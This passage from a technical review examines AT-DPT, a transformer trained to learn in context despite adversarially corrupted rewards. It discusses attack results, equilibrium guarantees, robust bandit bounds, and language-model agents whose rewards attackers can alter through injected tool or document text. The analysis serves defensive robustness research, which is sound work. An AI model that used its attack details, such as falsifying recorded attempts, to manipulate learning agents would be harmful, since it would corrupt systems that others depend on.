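In Darkroom2, the learner moves around a 5 × 5 grid for 200 steps and can see only its own position. One hidden cell gives a reward of 1 at each step and another gives 2. The attacker can raise or lower a reward by 1. Higher scores are better, and ε is again 0.4.

| Learner | Attacker trained against AT-DPT | Attacker trained against this learner | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
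| AT-DPT | 242.2 | 242.2 | 267.4 |
| DPT | 216.1 | 143.5 | 306.8 |
| Natural policy gradient | 237.2 | 228.9 | 241.7 |
| Q-learning | 198.1 | 224.7 | 225.6 |

The trade-off for robustness is larger here, since AT-DPT scores about 13% less than DPT when there is no attack. Under the first attacker, its lead over natural policy gradient, an ordinary single-task method, is within the margin of error. But natural policy gradient and Q-learning had 100 episodes to learn each task, while AT-DPT started with an empty record.

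These learners can respond to corrupted rewards differently from Q-learning. In one attack from the middle of training, the attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3, which would only have strengthened a Q-learning agent's preference for that goal. The DPT had never encountered a reward of 3 and stopped at a low-reward cell instead. After another round of training, the change no longer affected it.

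The researchers also ran tests in a simulated 3D room, where the learner sees small images and has to find the correct box out of four. At ε = 0.4, AT-DPT scored 104.8 under its own attackers, and the single-task method PPO scored 83.5. At ε = 0.1, PPO scored slightly higher than AT-DPT, 117.9 to 111.1.

### Attackers unlike those in training

AT-DPT does well against attackers trained against other learners, such as Thompson sampling or UCB, but these attackers are all non-adaptive and have the same budget. The results are very different when an adaptive attacker targets a learner trained only against non-adaptive ones. The next table gives regret in the five-action problem, with ε = 0.4 and attackers trained for 400 rounds.

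| Learner | Adaptive attacker, trained against AT-DPT | Non-adaptive attacker, trained against AT-DPT | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained against adaptive attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| AT-DPT, trained against non-adaptive attackers | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| DPT | 97.9 | 61.6 | 12.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 90.2 | 106.3 | 9.1 |
| crUCB | 85.1 | 88.4 | 15.8 |

The second learner's regret rises from 22.8 to 88.1, which is no better than crUCB's or Thompson sampling's, given uncertainties of about 20 on the adaptive results. This contradicts Sasnauskas and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that performance doesn't degrade substantially against unseen adversaries. Training against adaptive attackers fixes the problem but raises regret without an attack from about 14 to 21. The researchers suggest mixing both kinds of attacker in training but leave this to future work.

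They also trained AT-DPT with an attack budget of 1 and tested it with larger ones. Its regret under trained attackers was 28.5 at a budget of 3 and 34.9 at a budget of 5, which they take as evidence that robustness transfers to stronger attacks. But under random attacks with a budget of 5, its regret was 69.8, higher than the 58.3 for an ordinary DPT and 41.9 for crUCB.

The trained attackers at a budget of 5 were probably weak. When the budget rose from 3 to 5, Thompson sampling's regret under attackers trained against it fell from 94.1 to 65.3. An attacker with the larger budget can use every attack that the smaller one allows, so its best attack must do at least as much harm. Twenty rounds were probably too few for these attackers to find good attacks.

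### What an equilibrium would guarantee

An exact equilibrium would guarantee that no other attacker of the same kind could stay within the budget and lower the learner's return in any task further than the equilibrium attacker does. If one could, that task's attacker would have switched to its method. The guarantee would apply only to the tasks and the kind of attacker in the equilibrium, so a non-adaptive equilibrium would not cover adaptive attackers.

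The earlier example shows why the learner needs an equilibrium and not just training against one attack. Suppose the attacker changes A's reward by 0.4 instead of 1, so that it reports 0.6 where A is good and 1 where A is bad. The record then contains both 0.6 and 1, a mixture that never occurred in training, and Lee and colleagues' theorem doesn't determine how the model reacts. If the new attack does more harm, the old combination of attack and model wasn't an equilibrium.

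Training against the new attack would teach the model to rely on whichever reward value it sees more often. If it tries A 20 times and sees a reward of 1 on 12 of those tries, the odds that A is good are 1.5⁴, or about five to one. At ε = 0.5, both kinds of task would produce the same records, and no training could help. Sasnauskas and colleagues therefore limit their argument to attacks that leave the true average rewards identifiable.

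They don't prove that their training reaches an equilibrium, even approximately, or that a small remaining error would do little harm. They expect such a proof to be difficult and leave it open. The equilibrium they define requires the learner to maximise its return, but their training teaches it to predict the best action, which leads to posterior sampling. At odds of five to one in favour of A, a posterior sampler still picks B about one time in six, even at the last step, when exploring is no longer useful and a learner that maximised its return would pick A.

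The results for random attacks suggest that AT-DPT and its trained attackers are some way from an equilibrium. In the first table, AT-DPT had a regret of 38.7 under random attacks and only 24.2 under attackers trained to harm it with the same budget. At an equilibrium, random attacks couldn't do more harm on average than the trained ones. They may do more harm here because the trained attackers are predictable. If an attacker usually lowers the best action's reward, an implausibly low reward is a clue that the action is good, and random attacks don't provide this clue.

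Another reason may be how the researchers tested AT-DPT. To avoid testing on the attackers used in training, they took attackers from a different training run. These attackers had trained against another copy of AT-DPT, so none had adapted to the finished model they faced. A harder test would freeze AT-DPT and train new attackers against it until they stopped improving. In any case, 24.2 is not the worst regret an attacker within the budget can cause.

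Besides corrupted rewards, a model may face tasks unlike those in training. The experiments with attackers don't test this, because they draw all test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. For uncorrupted rewards, Lee and colleagues bound a DPT's average regret if no task is more than C times as common in deployment as in training. The bound is proportional to C, so it is ten times as large if some tasks become ten times as common, and it doesn't cover tasks that were impossible in training. Because the bound is on the average over tasks, the model can still do badly on a rare one.

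### Bounds that cover every attacker

Unlike AT-DPT, the robust bandit algorithms have proven bounds that hold for every attacker in their model. Xu, Wang and Singh allow an attacker who knows the environment and the algorithm, and who changes rewards by at most C in total. If the learner assumes a limit C̄ above C, its expected regret over T steps with N actions is at most a constant times

√(NT ln N) + NC̄ + N.

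The bound is useless in the five-action test, where the total corruption was about 120. Ignoring the constant, it is about 63 + 600 + 5 = 668, while the regret over 500 steps can't exceed 500. A longer run doesn't help if the corrupted fraction stays the same, because the total corruption then grows in proportion to T. If the total stayed at 120 for a million steps, the bound would be about 3,400, or 0.0034 per step.

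The algorithm also did badly when Sasnauskas and colleagues set C̄ to the theoretically recommended value of 120. After k tries of an action, its bonus is C̄/(k + 1), so the bonus takes about 120 tries to fall to 1. Bringing it down that far for all five actions would take more tries than the whole run contains. The researchers got their best results with C̄ = 0.5, but the theorem doesn't cover that setting.

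Like the guarantee for Maity and Mitra's Q-learning, the guarantee for crUCB covers every attacker in its model but is too loose to be useful at this test's settings. Niss and Tewari let the attacker replace up to a fraction ε of each action's rewards with any values, and prove a regret bound on the order of √(NT log T) if ε is small enough. Part of their bound on the trimmed mean's error remains no matter how often the learner tries an action. For this test's noise and length, that part is about 0.9 at ε = 0.1 and about 15 at ε = 0.4, although the true average rewards all lie between 0 and 1.

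### Language models that read their own rewards

Sasnauskas and colleagues see language-model agents as an important application because attackers can already insert text into an agent's context through external tools and retrieved documents. No later work seems to have tested AT-DPT on such agents, but two 2026 papers studied how false rewards affect a language model that learns from its own record.

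*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) flipped, randomised or removed the rewards next to the models' recorded attempts but left the attempts unchanged. The models still improved over successive attempts at programming problems and science tasks, about as much as with true rewards. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), by contrast, the language model Qwen2.5-7B reached an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.715 with real rewards and consistently lower accuracy with spurious ones. Spurious rewards could still help on hard questions, where the model was usually wrong and negative feedback made it reconsider.

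Neither experiment used an attacker that searched for the most harmful rewards, so a small effect doesn't establish robustness. A model that mostly imitates the attempts in its record learns little from rewards, true or false, so corrupting them gives an attacker little control over it. An attacker would do better to falsify the attempts, which AT-DPT's training doesn't cover.
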